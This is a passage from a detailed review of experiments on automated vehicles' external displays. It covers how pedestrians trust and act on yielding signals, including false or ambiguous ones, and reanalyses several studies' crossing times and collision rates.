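Surveys suggest that people like displays much more than they would rely on them. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) asked 153 people how they would cross in front of a fully automated vehicle, first without a display and then with one. The display combined text, a speedometer, a pedestrian symbol, a label identifying the vehicle as automated and a loudspeaker. About 75% said they would trust the vehicle more with the display, and 20% said they would trust it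 less.

| How people said they would cross | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Cross immediately | 0.65% | 8.5% |
| Cross when the vehicle slows | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Cross when sure the vehicle has detected them | 21.6% | 28.1% |
| Wait for it to stop, then cross in front | 41.2% | 30.1% |
| Wait for it to stop, then cross behind | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Not cross | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Other | 2.6% | 3.3% |

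Only 13 people said they would cross immediately with the display, up from one without it. The combined share whose answers depended on the vehicle slowing or stopping was 68% without the display and 55% with it, so most respondents still expected to wait for some evidence from the vehicle's motion. They also ranked vehicle movement as the second most useful feature, behind the text.

These figures measure intentions, and respondents may have favoured the display because they all answered the version without it first, then read an explanation of what such displays do. They also did not have to judge an approaching car in the few seconds available at a kerb.

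A signal can make pedestrians cross earlier without making them feel much safer. In the 2022 Leeds experiment, participants rated after each crossing how safe they had felt, on a four-point scale. They crossed more than a second earlier with the headlights, but their average safety rating rose only from 3.36 to 3.38. The light band saved much less time, although the rating rose from 3.30 to 3.44. The difference between these increases was not significant, so feeling safer does not explain why people responded more strongly to the headlights.

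Self-reports were more informative in the experiment by Madigan and colleagues. When the researchers asked 31 participants what they had used to decide, 18 mentioned the car's speed, 11 whether it had stopped and 6 the light. In a later questionnaire, 18 people said the light had influenced them and 19 said it hadn't. Those who said it had influenced them did cross sooner when the light was on, while the others showed no reliable difference.

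An average time saving can therefore hide the difference between people who use the display and people who ignore it. This difference may be partly because some people don't understand the display. Of the 18 people who said the light had influenced them, 12 correctly took it to mean that the car was yielding or that it was safe to cross. In the interviews, 10 participants said they had no idea what the light meant.

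### Why an earlier crossing does not show over-reliance

The car was yielding in every case above where a display saved time. A pedestrian who steps out earlier because of a display may still be relying on the car's motion, but may need to see less of it or recognise it sooner.

In the headlight experiment, at 40 km/h with a 2-second gap, participants stepped out an average of 1.15 seconds after the first car had passed when the headlights flashed, and 3.4 seconds after when they didn't. At 1.15 seconds, the second car had been braking for about 2.6 seconds, had slowed to 24 km/h and was about 15 metres away. It had started braking 1.4 seconds before the first car passed, so even someone who stepped out immediately could have seen some of the braking. The time saving was the largest in the experiment, but because participants could have seen the car slowing, it can't show whether anyone ignored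 the motion.

A simplified version of the evidence-accumulation model by Pekkanen and colleagues explains why. In this version, which leaves out random noise, a person crosses when the combined evidence from the car's motion and the display reaches 1. The numbers below are invented. "Light weight" means the display adds 0.25 per second, and "heavy weight" means it adds 1.

| Evidence from the car's motion | No display | Light weight on the display | Heavy weight on the display |
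|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking: +0.25 per second | Crosses after 4 s | Crosses after 2 s | Crosses after 0.8 s |
| Obvious braking: +1 per second | Crosses after 1 s | Crosses after 0.8 s | Crosses after 0.5 s |
| No braking: −0.5 per second | Waits | Waits | Crosses after 2 s |

Whether a pedestrian gives the display a little weight or a lot, it saves more time when the car brakes gently, as the claim about unclear motion predicts. A pedestrian who gives it little weight crosses two seconds earlier in front of a gently braking car but still waits if the car doesn't brake, while one who gives it a lot of weight steps out in both cases. Researchers can't easily use time savings alone to tell the two apart, because they would also need to know how strong the motion evidence was and how cautious each pedestrian was.

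A display might prompt people to look for braking, helping them notice it sooner without adding evidence of its own. Attracting attention was apparently not enough, because the light band saved no time in the first block, before participants had learned what it meant. They were already watching for the second car, so the light may have had little attention left to attract. Knowing what the light means could still help by leading people to expect braking.

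In *Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior*, Holländer, Colley and colleagues (2019) found that displays helped people decide faster, although the vehicle's motion still seemed to be their main reason for crossing or waiting. In virtual reality, 32 participants met cars that approached from behind them or turned a corner towards them. The cars had a smiling grille, a traffic-light symbol, a waving robot driver or an inactive display. All of the active displays were truthful. Participants made the correct decision 98% of the time and decided fastest with the traffic-light symbol.

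Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tracked the gaze of 45 people as they crossed a virtual four-lane road. Participants looked at the approaching car's display for longer when it showed a state message such as "Braking" than when it showed an instruction such as "Walk". They may have been comparing the message with the car's motion, but Ye and colleagues interpret the longer gaze as a sign of mental effort and distraction. Most participants worked or did research in transport, so they may have understood the messages better than other pedestrians would.

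## Do people step out when the display says the vehicle is yielding and it is not?

In some experiments almost nobody stepped out, but in one about a third of the participants were on the road when the car drove past. Four experiments published between 2019 and 2026 included a display that falsely signalled yielding. They differed in how bright the signal was, how much time it left participants and how often participants had seen it work, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

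### The first false signal

Holländer and colleagues published what they believed was the first experiment on overtrust in vehicle displays. Eighteen people aged 18 to 80 each faced an approaching car 12 times in virtual reality. They knew that a green walking figure on the car meant it would stop and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. The symbol was always right for nine of them and wrong once, in the ninth trial, for the other nine. In that trial, some of the second group saw the walking figure on a car that kept its speed, and the rest saw the hand on a car that stopped.

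All nine waited. In the other 207 trials, everyone crossed when they saw the walking figure and waited when they saw the hand. All of this fits a single rule, which is to cross only if both the display and the car's motion show that the car is yielding. If they had followed only the display, or only the motion, some of the nine would have crossed.

However, each person met only one kind of mismatch, so nobody was shown to follow the whole rule. The people who saw the hand gave it as their reason for staying, so they may have obeyed it without checking the car, while those who saw the walking figure may have ignored it and watched the car. Because the researchers alternated the two mismatches, only four or five people met the dangerous one. Even if each had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would have been an 11% to 17% chance that none did.

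The participants were also slow to cross, stepping onto the road an average of 13.25 seconds after the trial began. A car that stays at 30 km/h needs only 4.7 seconds to cover the 39 metres from where it appeared. The 13.25 seconds include a walk of about three metres along the pavement, but most people probably still stepped out after the car had stopped. People who usually wait that long are unlikely to walk in front of a car that never slows, whatever it displays.

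In the Leeds experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, participants had less time to watch the car and more practice with the light. The car came round a blind bend, so they could not see it early and cross before it braked. Before the first failure trial, the car had yielded in all 18 trials with the light on and in only 6 of the 18 trials without it. Participants therefore had good reason to wait for the light.

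In the first failure trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, and the car drove on at 48 km/h. Nineteen of the 53 participants in the analysis (36%) were on the road when it passed. The participants had each already met 12 non-yielding cars without a light, and only four had ever been on the road when one passed. The people, car and speed were the same, so the light almost certainly accounts for the difference.

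The 36% counts people who were still in the road when the car arrived, whether or not it hit them. The road was 4.19 metres wide and the car 1.90 metres, so a car driving in the middle would have missed anyone less than about 1.1 metres from the kerb. Some participants had walked further than that, and the car hit them. The figure may understate how many people responded to the light, because it leaves out anyone who stepped out and got back to the pavement in time.

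In the recorded walking paths, almost everyone walked to the edge of the road and stopped. Those who followed the light set off right after it came on. About two seconds later, some of them noticed that the car was not stopping and stepped back.

### How much time the light left

The car was 2.8 seconds away when the false light came on. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a pedestrian needs 3.0 seconds to cross the 4.19-metre road, so someone who set off the instant the light came on would still have been on the road when the car arrived, unless it slowed down.

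The table shows where a pedestrian would be when the car arrived, depending on how soon they set off. It assumes that they start at the edge of the road and reach full walking speed at once, and that the car is in the middle of the road.

| Delay between the light and the first step (s) | Distance into the road when the car arrives (m) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | Past the car's path, almost across |
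| 0.5 | 3.3 | Just past the car's path |
| 1.0 | 2.6 | In the car's path |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | In the car's path |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | At the near edge of the car's path |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | On the road, short of the car |

In the experiments on motion cues, many people stepped out early because the gap looked big enough, whether or not the car was yielding. Here the gap was too short for that. Hardly anyone accepts a gap of less than three seconds, and these participants hadn't accepted this one when there was no light, so those who stepped out must have expected the car to slow.

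People could check the light against the car's motion, but it took time. A person who waited two seconds after the light came on would have seen the car 11 metres away and still at full speed. After one second there was much less to see, because a car that had started braking when the light came on, at the harder of the experiment's two rates, would have been only 1.5 metres further back than one that hadn't braked.

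For half of the participants, the light had always come on one second before the car began to brake, so they had no reason to expect braking in that first second. Anyone in this group who stepped out within that second moved before there was any evidence that the signal was false. They failed to wait for confirmation, which is a different mistake from seeing that the car is not slowing and crossing anyway.

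The other half were used to a light that came on one second after braking began, when the car had normally slowed to 37 or 40 km/h. A car still travelling at 48 km/h when the light came on was therefore unusual for them. Nine of these 25 people were on the road when the car passed, compared with 10 of the 28 who were used to the early light. The difference in speed may have been too small to notice at a glance.

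### How the sample, the light and the instructions affect the figure

The 36% figure omits seven of the 60 recruits, whom the researchers excluded for repeatedly walking in front of non-yielding cars. Five were in the late-light group and two in the early-light group. *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* (Kaleefathullah, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives some of their reasons. One participant had forgotten the car was automated. Another said he always expected automated vehicles to stop for him in real life, and behaved the same way in the simulator.

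Leaving these people out gives a clean baseline but also removes some who may have trusted the car itself too much. The share for all 60 would be between 32% and 43%, depending on what the seven did in the first failure trial. Kaleefathullah and colleagues report that their results were generally the same with everyone included.

The researchers also made the light hard to miss. According to Kaleefathullah, three people in a pilot study compared a blue band, a white band and a wider, brighter white band that also covered the grille, and they rated the brightest design the most visible. The researchers chose it because they wanted to test misuse, not whether people noticed the light. The 36% therefore applies to people who had almost certainly seen the signal. A fainter light might mislead fewer people, but it would also help fewer people when the signal is correct.

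The consent form defined what the light meant and didn't mention that it could fail. Participants were instructed to cross or not "depending on the yielding behavior of the vehicle", which some may have taken as a reason to watch the car and others the light. It is a separate question whether following a light with a perfect record was a mistake.

### After the first failure

Participants in the Leeds experiment rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. The table gives the averages from the thesis, which excluded six people instead of seven. The columns for before and after the first failure each cover the six trials with a truthful light in the block nearest that failure.

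| Group | Before the first failure | First failure | After the first failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light one second before braking | 8.1 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Light one second after braking | 7.4 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 2.1 |

Trust fell sharply and then mostly recovered. In the early-light group, it stayed significantly lower than before the failure. The drop in the late-light group was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

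In the second failure trial, 12 trials after the first, none of the 28 people in the early-light group were on the road when the car passed, but 5 of the 25 in the late-light group were. According to the thesis, all five had also been on the road in the first failure trial, so the second failure did not mislead anyone new. The researchers had instead expected people who were used to an early light to be the easiest to mislead.

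Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early-light group had learned to wait for the car to brake. If the light comes on early, a person can watch the car for a moment and still cross sooner than they would without the light. Waiting after a late light removes most of that benefit.

The timing of ordinary crossings partly supports this. Both groups became more cautious after the first failure, entering the road significantly later than before, but the change was larger in the early-light group. At 7.5 seconds into a trial, its members had walked 0.6 to 1.0 metres less than before the failure, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 metres less in the late-light group. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, describe it as speculation and want the experiment repeated. The difference also depends on only five people.

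The groups are also harder to compare because the light in the failure trials came on at 38 metres for everybody, which matched neither group's usual signal. Judging from the car's speed and braking, the early-light group was used to seeing it at about 46 or 56 metres, and the late-light group at about 21 or 31 metres. The false light came on earlier than the late-light group was used to, so some people in that group may have thought they had more room than usual.

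In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, seven of the nine people who saw the car contradict its display hesitated in that trial. Their ratings of safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car all dropped sharply, then recovered in the next trial. At the end, 12 of the 18 participants said they had noticed nothing special about the car, and 16 said it had behaved as expected, although nine had seen a contradiction.

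Holländer and colleagues concluded that this quick recovery of trust could lead to overtrust. They may be right, but their participants' behaviour doesn't show it, because nobody acted on the false signal. People who check a display against the vehicle's motion risk little by trusting it again, since they are likely to notice the next error too. Recovered trust is dangerous for people who have stopped checking, and this experiment did not identify any.

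The researchers also compared the two groups' ratings over all 12 trials. The group that experienced the malfunction gave significantly higher ratings for safety and confidence, with an average safety score of 4.31 out of 5 compared with 3.88. The researchers attributed these differences to the malfunction, although a malfunction would be expected to lower the ratings. The sharp drop in the ninth trial is better evidence that the mismatch mattered.

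In a video experiment reported in *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), participants soon returned to their earlier crossing behaviour after a car failed to yield, but their trust took longer to recover.

### Ratings of a vehicle with a false light

A false signal can also influence people's judgement of a vehicle without making them step out. Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, showed 12 short videos to 149 people aged 19 to 71. The videos were set in a shared space, a street without signs or markings to show who goes first. A small car or a bus approached at 30 km/h, then either braked almost to a stop or kept its speed.

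The vehicle had no light, a steady light that showed only that it was driving itself, or a light that began to pulse at 25 metres to signal yielding. Each video ended with the vehicle 11 metres away. Viewers then rated how willing they would be to cross from 1 to 7.

| Vehicle and motion | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Car keeps its speed | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
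| Bus brakes | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus keeps its speed | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

The pulsing light raised viewers' willingness to cross by 1.7 to 1.9 points over no light in all four cases, whether or not the vehicle braked. If viewers had been checking the light against the motion, it should have made a large difference when the vehicle braked and little when it didn't. They seem to have added the two kinds of evidence together. The motion still mattered, since they were less willing to cross in front of a vehicle that showed the light but didn't brake than in front of a braking vehicle with no light.

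The averages may combine people who believed the light with others who discounted it, as in the first failure trial at Leeds. When the car kept its speed, answers varied more with the false light than with no light (standard deviation 2.02 against 1.35). Willingness to cross also correlated strongly with how helpful people had found the light (0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus), and much less with how helpful they had found the vehicle's motion (0.24 and 0.30).

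Viewers also rated whether the vehicle's behaviour had made them safer. When the vehicle did not yield, both the car and the bus scored 2.37 without a light, but with the false pulsing light the car scored 3.58 and the bus 3.73. Part of this increase came from having any light at all, because a steady light scored 3.17 on the car and 2.97 on the bus. For the car, the difference between the steady and pulsing lights did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

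These viewers relied on what a tutorial had told them the light meant. They had not learned from experience that it was reliable, since it was false in two of the four videos in which it pulsed, and the order was random. Lau and colleagues excluded people who were unsure about the vehicle's motion or had not noticed it change, so these viewers had not simply failed to see it.

Still, the method probably made people rely more on the light. Speed is harder to judge on a home computer than at the roadside, while a pulsing light is easy to see on both. The light had been pulsing for only about 1.7 seconds when the vehicle reached 11 metres. Participants also took no risk by answering a questionnaire. In the earlier test-track study by Dey and colleagues, which used a real car, people relied on the car's motion when it contradicted the display.

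*Highly Automated Vehicles' Implicitly and Explicitly Communicated Intents to Interact with Pedestrians* (Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from similar online experiments with people from five countries. All five samples relied too much on the light when it contradicted the vehicle's motion. These were also online ratings, so they confirm that a false light affects people's judgement but don't show how many would step out.

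### Younger and older adults, by day and by night

The newest simulator evidence suggests that a false light has much less effect. In *Crossing in the dark*, Lee and colleagues tested 29 adults aged 18 to 35 and 17 aged 64 to 77 at Leeds. As in the 2022 headlight experiment, participants could cross between two cars. The second car followed 3 or 5 seconds behind the first at 40 or 48 km/h. It either kept its speed or began to brake 30 metres away.

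Each participant completed 32 ordinary trials in daylight and 32 at night. In half of the trials where the car braked, a slowly pulsing cyan light band came on as braking began. Participants knew what the light meant. After each set of 32 trials, they completed one trial with a false signal.

Lee and colleagues counted a crossing as early if it began before the car had slowed to two-thirds of its original speed. A light that correctly signaled that the car was yielding made no difference to when early crossings began, but it made late crossings begin sooner. With the light, late crossings began 6.38 seconds after the gap opened, compared with 6.96 seconds without it.

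Late crossings also began later at night than by day, but only without the light. In a separate test, participants pressed a button when they noticed the light, and neither the time of day nor their age significantly affected how far away the car was when they pressed it, so the night-time difference was probably not because the light was easier to see in the dark. Older adults waited longer than younger ones before a late crossing (7.21 seconds against 6.13), and the light shortened the wait by a similar amount for both groups.

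Based on the speeds and braking distances, the braking car stopped about 6.1 seconds after the gap opened, on average over the four combinations of speed and gap. Even with the light, the average late crossing began about a third of a second after the car stopped. The light made people hesitate less, but they typically still waited for the car to stop, as people who check its motion would.

In the two false-signal trials, the second car was 3 seconds behind the first and drove on at 48 km/h. The false light had no significant effect on whether people crossed, in either age group or at either time of day. Yet according to the abstract, the failure trial "mainly affected younger pedestrians". This claim is based on collision rates among younger adults, who had one collision with the false light (1.72%) and four without a light (0.43%).

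The two percentages are not comparable. The 0.43% is four collisions in all 928 trials in which younger adults met a non-yielding car without a light, including trials with longer gaps and lower speeds than those with the false light. The researchers' plot of the collisions covers only trials with the same speed and gap as the false-light trials. There were 232 of these without a light, and dividing the four collisions by 232 gives exactly the same rate as with the false light.

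| Age group | Collisions with the false light | Collisions with no light, same speed and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 1 of 58 trials (1.72%) | 4 of 232 trials (1.72%) |
| Older | 0 of 34 trials | 1 of 136 trials (0.74%) |

The collisions therefore don't suggest that the false light affected younger people more, and a single collision couldn't have established that anyway. The other evidence on age is also indirect. Lee and colleagues cite a video study, *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022), as finding that acceptance fell less among older people after a malfunction.

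Lee and colleagues' statistical model estimated that the false light multiplied the odds of crossing by about 1.7, but the effect was not statistically significant. The margin of error implies a range from about 0.6 to 4.8, so the false light could be harmless or could lead a fair number of people into the road.

After the experiment, Lee and colleagues asked participants what information they had used to decide. Thirty-three of the 46 mentioned speed, 24 distance, 17 the gap and 12 whether the car stopped. Only 5 mentioned the light. But when the researchers asked directly whether the light had affected their crossing, 29 said yes.

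The wording of the question matters. Kaleefathullah asked participants how important each of four listed kinds of information had been. Of the 54 participants, 43 rated the light slightly important or important, and 51 rated speed that way. In both experiments people answered after they had seen the light fail, which may have made them less willing to admit they had relied on it. The five spontaneous mentions are therefore not a count of the people who used the light.

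### Why the results differ

The table compares the conditions in which people first met a false yielding signal. It leaves out practice trials.

| Experiment | Truthful yielding signals seen beforehand | Time to arrival when the false signal began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holländer and colleagues | About 4 | Up to 4.7 s | None of the 4 or 5 people stepped out |
| Kaleefathullah and colleagues | 18 | 2.8 s | 19 of 53 people were on the road when the car passed |
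| Lau and colleagues | Varied with the random order | 3.0 s | Willingness to cross rose by 1.7 to 1.9 points out of 7 |
| Lee and colleagues | 8 | About 2.2 s | No significant effect on crossing, and 1 collision in 92 trials |

Sample size can explain why nobody stepped out in the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between the two Leeds experiments. In the 2026 experiment, people crossed in front of a non-yielding car with no light in about 14% of the trials with a 3-second gap. If 36% of those who would otherwise have stayed had also crossed because of the false light, the figure would have risen to about 45%. That fivefold increase in the odds is at the very limit of what is compatible with the model. A smaller effect is possible, but one as large as in 2020 is unlikely.

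The two experiments also counted different outcomes. The 36% includes everyone who was on the road when the car passed, even those just beyond the kerb, whereas the 1.72% covers only collisions, so comparing these figures exaggerates the disagreement. The analysis of crossing decisions is a fairer comparison and still suggests a smaller effect in the 2026 experiment.

Brightness and timing probably account for some of this. The white band in 2020 was thick and also covered the grille. The cyan band in 2026 ran only around the windscreen and roof, and it pulsed about a third as often. In the 2022 experiment, people who had to press a button when they saw the same cyan band pressed it about 0.9 seconds after the band came on.

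If the false light in the 2026 study came on at 30 metres, as the truthful one did, the car would have been about 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, from the pedestrian after a similar delay. A car at full speed is an obvious threat at that distance, so many participants may never have had a moment when the light was noticeable and crossing still seemed reasonable.

The timing of the light relative to braking is a less likely cause. In the 2020 study, the same proportion of people stepped out in the first failure trial whether they were used to seeing the light before or after the car began to brake. The time people had to act on the false light before the danger became obvious probably mattered more.

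The crossing task also differed. In the 2020 study, people walked to the kerb and waited for a single car, and the light was often the first sign of what the car would do. In the 2026 study, they watched a gap open between two cars and could cross before any light came on. The false light could therefore influence only those who had waited, who were probably more cautious.

Participants had also formed different habits by the time they met the false light. In the 2020 study, with an early light and gentle braking, people had walked an average of 2.5 metres into the road by 7.5 seconds into the trial, when the car would still have needed more than a second to stop. They had learned to use the time the light gave them. In the 2026 study, late crossings began, on average, only after the car had stopped, and someone who waits that long will still be on the pavement when a non-yielding car goes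 past.

The 2020 participants may have formed the bolder habit because they had more practice with the light. They had seen it work 18 times before it first failed, compared with 8 times in 2026, and it had come on for three-quarters of the yielding cars instead of half. But neither experiment varied the amount of practice before the first failure, and the online ratings show that a false light can influence people with almost no practice.

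None of the four experiments varied only the brightness of the light, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from brightness and how much from practice, timing or the task. They also can't show whether the 19 people at Leeds would have stepped out in front of a real car. Even in the simulator, some of them backed away once they saw that the car wasn't slowing, so they were still watching its motion after acting on the light.

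## What happens when the vehicle brakes, but not for the pedestrian?

Waiting to see the car slow protects a pedestrian from the false signals in the previous experiments, because those cars never slowed. It gives less protection when a car brakes for a red light, a queue or another pedestrian. To avoid stepping out in front of that car, the person waiting has to judge where it will stop or why it is slowing.

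### A queue at the traffic lights

Lee and colleagues created this situation in their 2024 headset experiment. Two cars stood at a red light 34 metres to the participant's left, and two more approached from the right at 48 km/h, three seconds apart. The first always drove past and joined the queue. As it passed, the second car, then 40 metres away, began to brake. It either yielded, stopping 3 metres short of the participant, or braked more gently to join the queue. Participants could cross the single lane between the two moving cars if they felt comfortable.

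Each person completed 90 trials in three blocks of 30. One block had no display, one had a slowly pulsing cyan light band and one had flashing headlights. In every block, the car yielded in 24 trials and queued in 6. Nobody told participants what the signals meant. Each signal came on whenever the second car began to brake, whatever the reason, so participants could tell a yielding car from a queueing one only by its motion.

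The next table, calculated from the two braking rates (2.43 and 1.52 metres per second squared), compares the motion of the two cars.

| Seconds after braking starts | Yielding car: speed (km/h) | Yielding car: distance (m) | Queueing car: speed (km/h) | Queueing car: distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 40.0 | 48 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 39 | 27.8 | 43 | 27.4 |
| 2 | 31 | 18.1 | 37 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 22 | 10.7 | 32 | 6.6 |
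| 3.8 | 15 | 6.6 | 27 | Passing the pedestrian |

After one second, the cars' positions differ by less than half a metre and their speeds by about 3 km/h. After three seconds, the difference is clear, but by then the queueing car is less than a second away.

The car's motion does show from the start whether it is yielding. The rate of change of tau begins at −0.46 for the yielding car, just above the −0.5 needed to stop in time, and at −0.66 for the queueing car. But to tell the difference, a pedestrian has to judge how hard the car is braking, which is more difficult than noticing that it is braking.

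### What the headlights changed

When the car yielded, the 29 people in the analysis crossed in every trial. When it braked to queue, they crossed in more than half of the trials, mostly as soon as the gap opened. Those early crossings were fairly safe, because crossing the lane takes about 3 seconds at an ordinary walking speed and the queueing car took 3.8 seconds to arrive.

The risky crossings began between the early and late peaks in crossing times, when the car was 6 to 39 metres away. The table shows each kind of crossing as a share of trials.

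| | No display | Light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing car: all crossings | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Queueing car: crossings between the peaks | 11% | 7% | 17% |
| Yielding car: crossings between the peaks | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Yielding car: crossings when it had stopped or nearly stopped | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Crossings between the peaks were at least about twice as common when the car was yielding as when it was queueing. People had more opportunity to cross in front of the yielding car, which spent about 3.9 seconds in that range of distances, compared with 3.0 for the queueing car. That can explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, so people seem to have sometimes distinguished the two kinds of braking even before the car had almost stopped.

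Flashing headlights raised crossings between the peaks by roughly 60% in front of both the yielding and the non-yielding car. If the headlights had only helped people recognise a yielding car sooner, the increase should have occurred only in front of the yielding car. Participants still used the motion, since with the headlights flashing they crossed between the peaks twice as often when the car was yielding as when it was not. People seem to have added the evidence from the lights to the evidence from the motion, as in the online ratings of vehicles with false lights.

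People crossed in front of a queueing car in 57% of trials both with headlights and without a display, which suggests that the headlights moved some crossings from the safe early period into the risky later one. Subtracting the later crossings from the totals leaves early crossings in about 46% of trials without a display and 40% with headlights, a difference Lee and colleagues did not test. They did find that people who crossed in front of a queueing car started later with headlights, an average of 0.18 seconds after the gap opened, compared with 0.07 seconds in the other two blocks. Some people may have paused to look for the flash and then set off with less time to spare.

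The queueing car hit a participant in 14 trials, 11 of them with flashing headlights. The collision rate was about 6% in the 174 queueing trials with headlights and 0.9% in the 348 others, and the headlights differed significantly from each of the other conditions. However, the 14 collisions involved only five people. Lee and colleagues also excluded a thirtieth participant, whom the car had hit in 17 of 18 queueing trials. These collisions happened both with and without a display, so that person may have assumed that any slowing car would stop.

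The light band caused no detectable increase in risky crossings or collisions, but it also brought no detectable benefit when the car was yielding. Participants received no explanation of the band, whereas flashing headlights were probably familiar to most of them. The result therefore doesn't show that a light band is safer than headlights once people understand it.

### Growing caution

Participants became more careful as the experiment went on. Thirteen of the 14 collisions happened in a participant's first two blocks, and 9 of the 11 collisions with headlights happened in the first or second queueing trial of a block. There were too few collisions for the researchers to fit a statistical model that included block order.

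In the queueing trials, participants who crossed set off sooner as they gained experience, while the share who crossed stayed at roughly half to two-thirds. They either crossed immediately or did not cross, which was the safest response to a car that might not stop. But this pattern appeared in all three conditions, so participants may have learned how the cars moved rather than learned to doubt the signal.

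The yielding trials are more informative about the signal. In these trials, crossing initiation time appeared to rise over the block with either display and to fall without one. The longer waits suggest that participants wanted to see more braking before they crossed. Lee and colleagues concluded that people had learned not to base their decisions on the headlights alone. This is a reasonable reading, but participants learned this in an experiment where one signalling car in five failed to stop for them. Pedestrians in real traffic might meet such cars much less often, and the first one could kill them.

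### "I am braking" and "I intend to yield to you"

The signals in the queueing trials came on with the brakes, so in effect they accurately reported the vehicle's state, but participants could take them as messages about its intent. Eisele, Kraus and colleagues tested this confusion directly in *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2025). Participants watched videos of an approaching automated vehicle, indicated when they would start to cross, and repeatedly rated their trust in the vehicle. Its display meant either "I am braking" or "I intend to yield to you".

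The state message is easier to check and, in principle, is also true whoever or whatever the car is braking for. The intent message is meant for a particular person, so others who see it may wrongly think it is meant for them.

Participants understood from both displays when a car was going to yield. But when the car braked for another reason, they repeatedly misread the "I am braking" display as a sign that it would yield to them. Eisele and colleagues concluded that this display had more potential to mislead than the intent display.

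Comparing a light that means "I am braking" with the car's motion does not correct a pedestrian's mistaken belief that the car is braking for them, because the light's message is accurate. Neither the light nor the deceleration necessarily shows whether the car is braking for the pedestrian. An accurate intent display can show this, because the car can slow for a queue while its yield signal stays off.

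Participants' ratings of the two displays as products to use did not differ, so a developer who only asked people how much they liked each one could have missed the problem. Because the experiment used videos, it does not show how often the misreading would lead someone to step into the road.

Context may reduce such misreadings. In *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, a doctoral thesis based on five experiments, Eisele (2025) found that the surrounding situation significantly influenced how pedestrians understood a display's message. A visible red light or queue, for example, shows pedestrians another reason the vehicle might be braking. But visible context is not always enough. Participants in the 2024 queueing experiment could see the queue and still crossed more often between the peaks when the headlights flashed.

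### A dark display as a warning

Once people expect a display to light up for them, they also learn something when it stays dark. When either display stayed dark in the experiment by Eisele and colleagues, it drew participants' attention to the car's failure to yield.

The meaning of an unlit display depends on what the display signals. An unlit state display means the car is not braking, which a pedestrian could in principle also tell from its motion. If an intent display is unlit while the car visibly slows, the car is probably slowing for something other than the pedestrian. The unlit intent display is the more useful warning, because the slowing alone would encourage the pedestrian to cross.

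The absence of a yield signal is useful only if pedestrians know that the car has a display and that it is working. Many cars on a real street would have no display, so an unlit front could mean that the car will not yield, that it has not detected the pedestrian, that its display has failed, or that it never had one.

Displays on some cars can change how people respond to cars without them. In a video experiment, *Equipping Vehicles with Novel eHMIs Potentially Changes How Pedestrians Interact with Vehicles* (2023) varied the share of simulated traffic that had a front brake light. This share affected people's willingness to cross in front of cars without the light, whether or not those cars yielded. The size and direction of the effect depended on how far away the car was, so people did not become uniformly more cautious around cars without the light.

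Eisele also found that the effects of exposure extended to conventional vehicles, depended on how common displays were in traffic, and varied between individuals. A person who has learned to treat a dark display as a warning might wait unnecessarily for a conventional car that is yielding, while someone who has not learned this gets no warning from a dark display.

A car can avoid some of this ambiguity by signalling that it will not yield. *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs* compared explicit and implicit displays of this message in videos shown to 25 people, and both kinds performed better than no display. But people may follow such a signal even when it is wrong, as they seem to have done with the yellow hand in the experiment by Holländer and colleagues.

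In the experiment by Eisele and colleagues, participants' trust fell sharply after the vehicle failed to yield, and it recovered more slowly than their crossing behaviour. People who cross normally while still distrusting a vehicle may be judging each approach on its own evidence, or they may have decided that the failure was rare enough to ignore. The speed of recovery alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

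### Signals meant for someone else

A car that brakes for another pedestrian poses the same problem as one that brakes for a queue. In the 2024 experiment, the queueing car stopped about 19 metres past the participant. A car yielding to someone about 22 metres past the participant, and stopping 3 metres short of them, would have moved in exactly the same way. Its yield signal would have been accurate for that person but not for the participant.

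Kaleefathullah and colleagues gave this as one way the failures they simulated could happen in real traffic. But a car stopping for someone slightly further on would already be slowing as it approached the first pedestrian, unlike the car in their failure trials, so the error would be harder to see.

*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), a review of research on traffic with several pedestrians or vehicles, describes evidence that people respond to signals meant for others. Displays that did not show who they were for made people more willing to cross than no display did, and one study found this even when the car was yielding to another pedestrian. Having other people around also made crossing situations more uncertain and the displays less clear.

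Conversely, pedestrians sometimes don't realize that a signal is for them. The same review describes a study of light displays in a shared space in which most participants noticed the signal but did not assume it was for them, although nobody else was in the scene. Pedestrians who are unsure whom a signal is for can therefore cross when they shouldn't or wait when they needn't. Crossing wrongly is more dangerous, but waiting unnecessarily removes the time saving that is the main reason for having the display.

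Both mistakes are particularly easy to make with a pulsing light band. Wilbrink and Oehl (2026) point out in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* that the band sends the same signal to everyone who can see it, and that it shows that the vehicle intends to yield but not where it will stop.

### Vehicles from both sides

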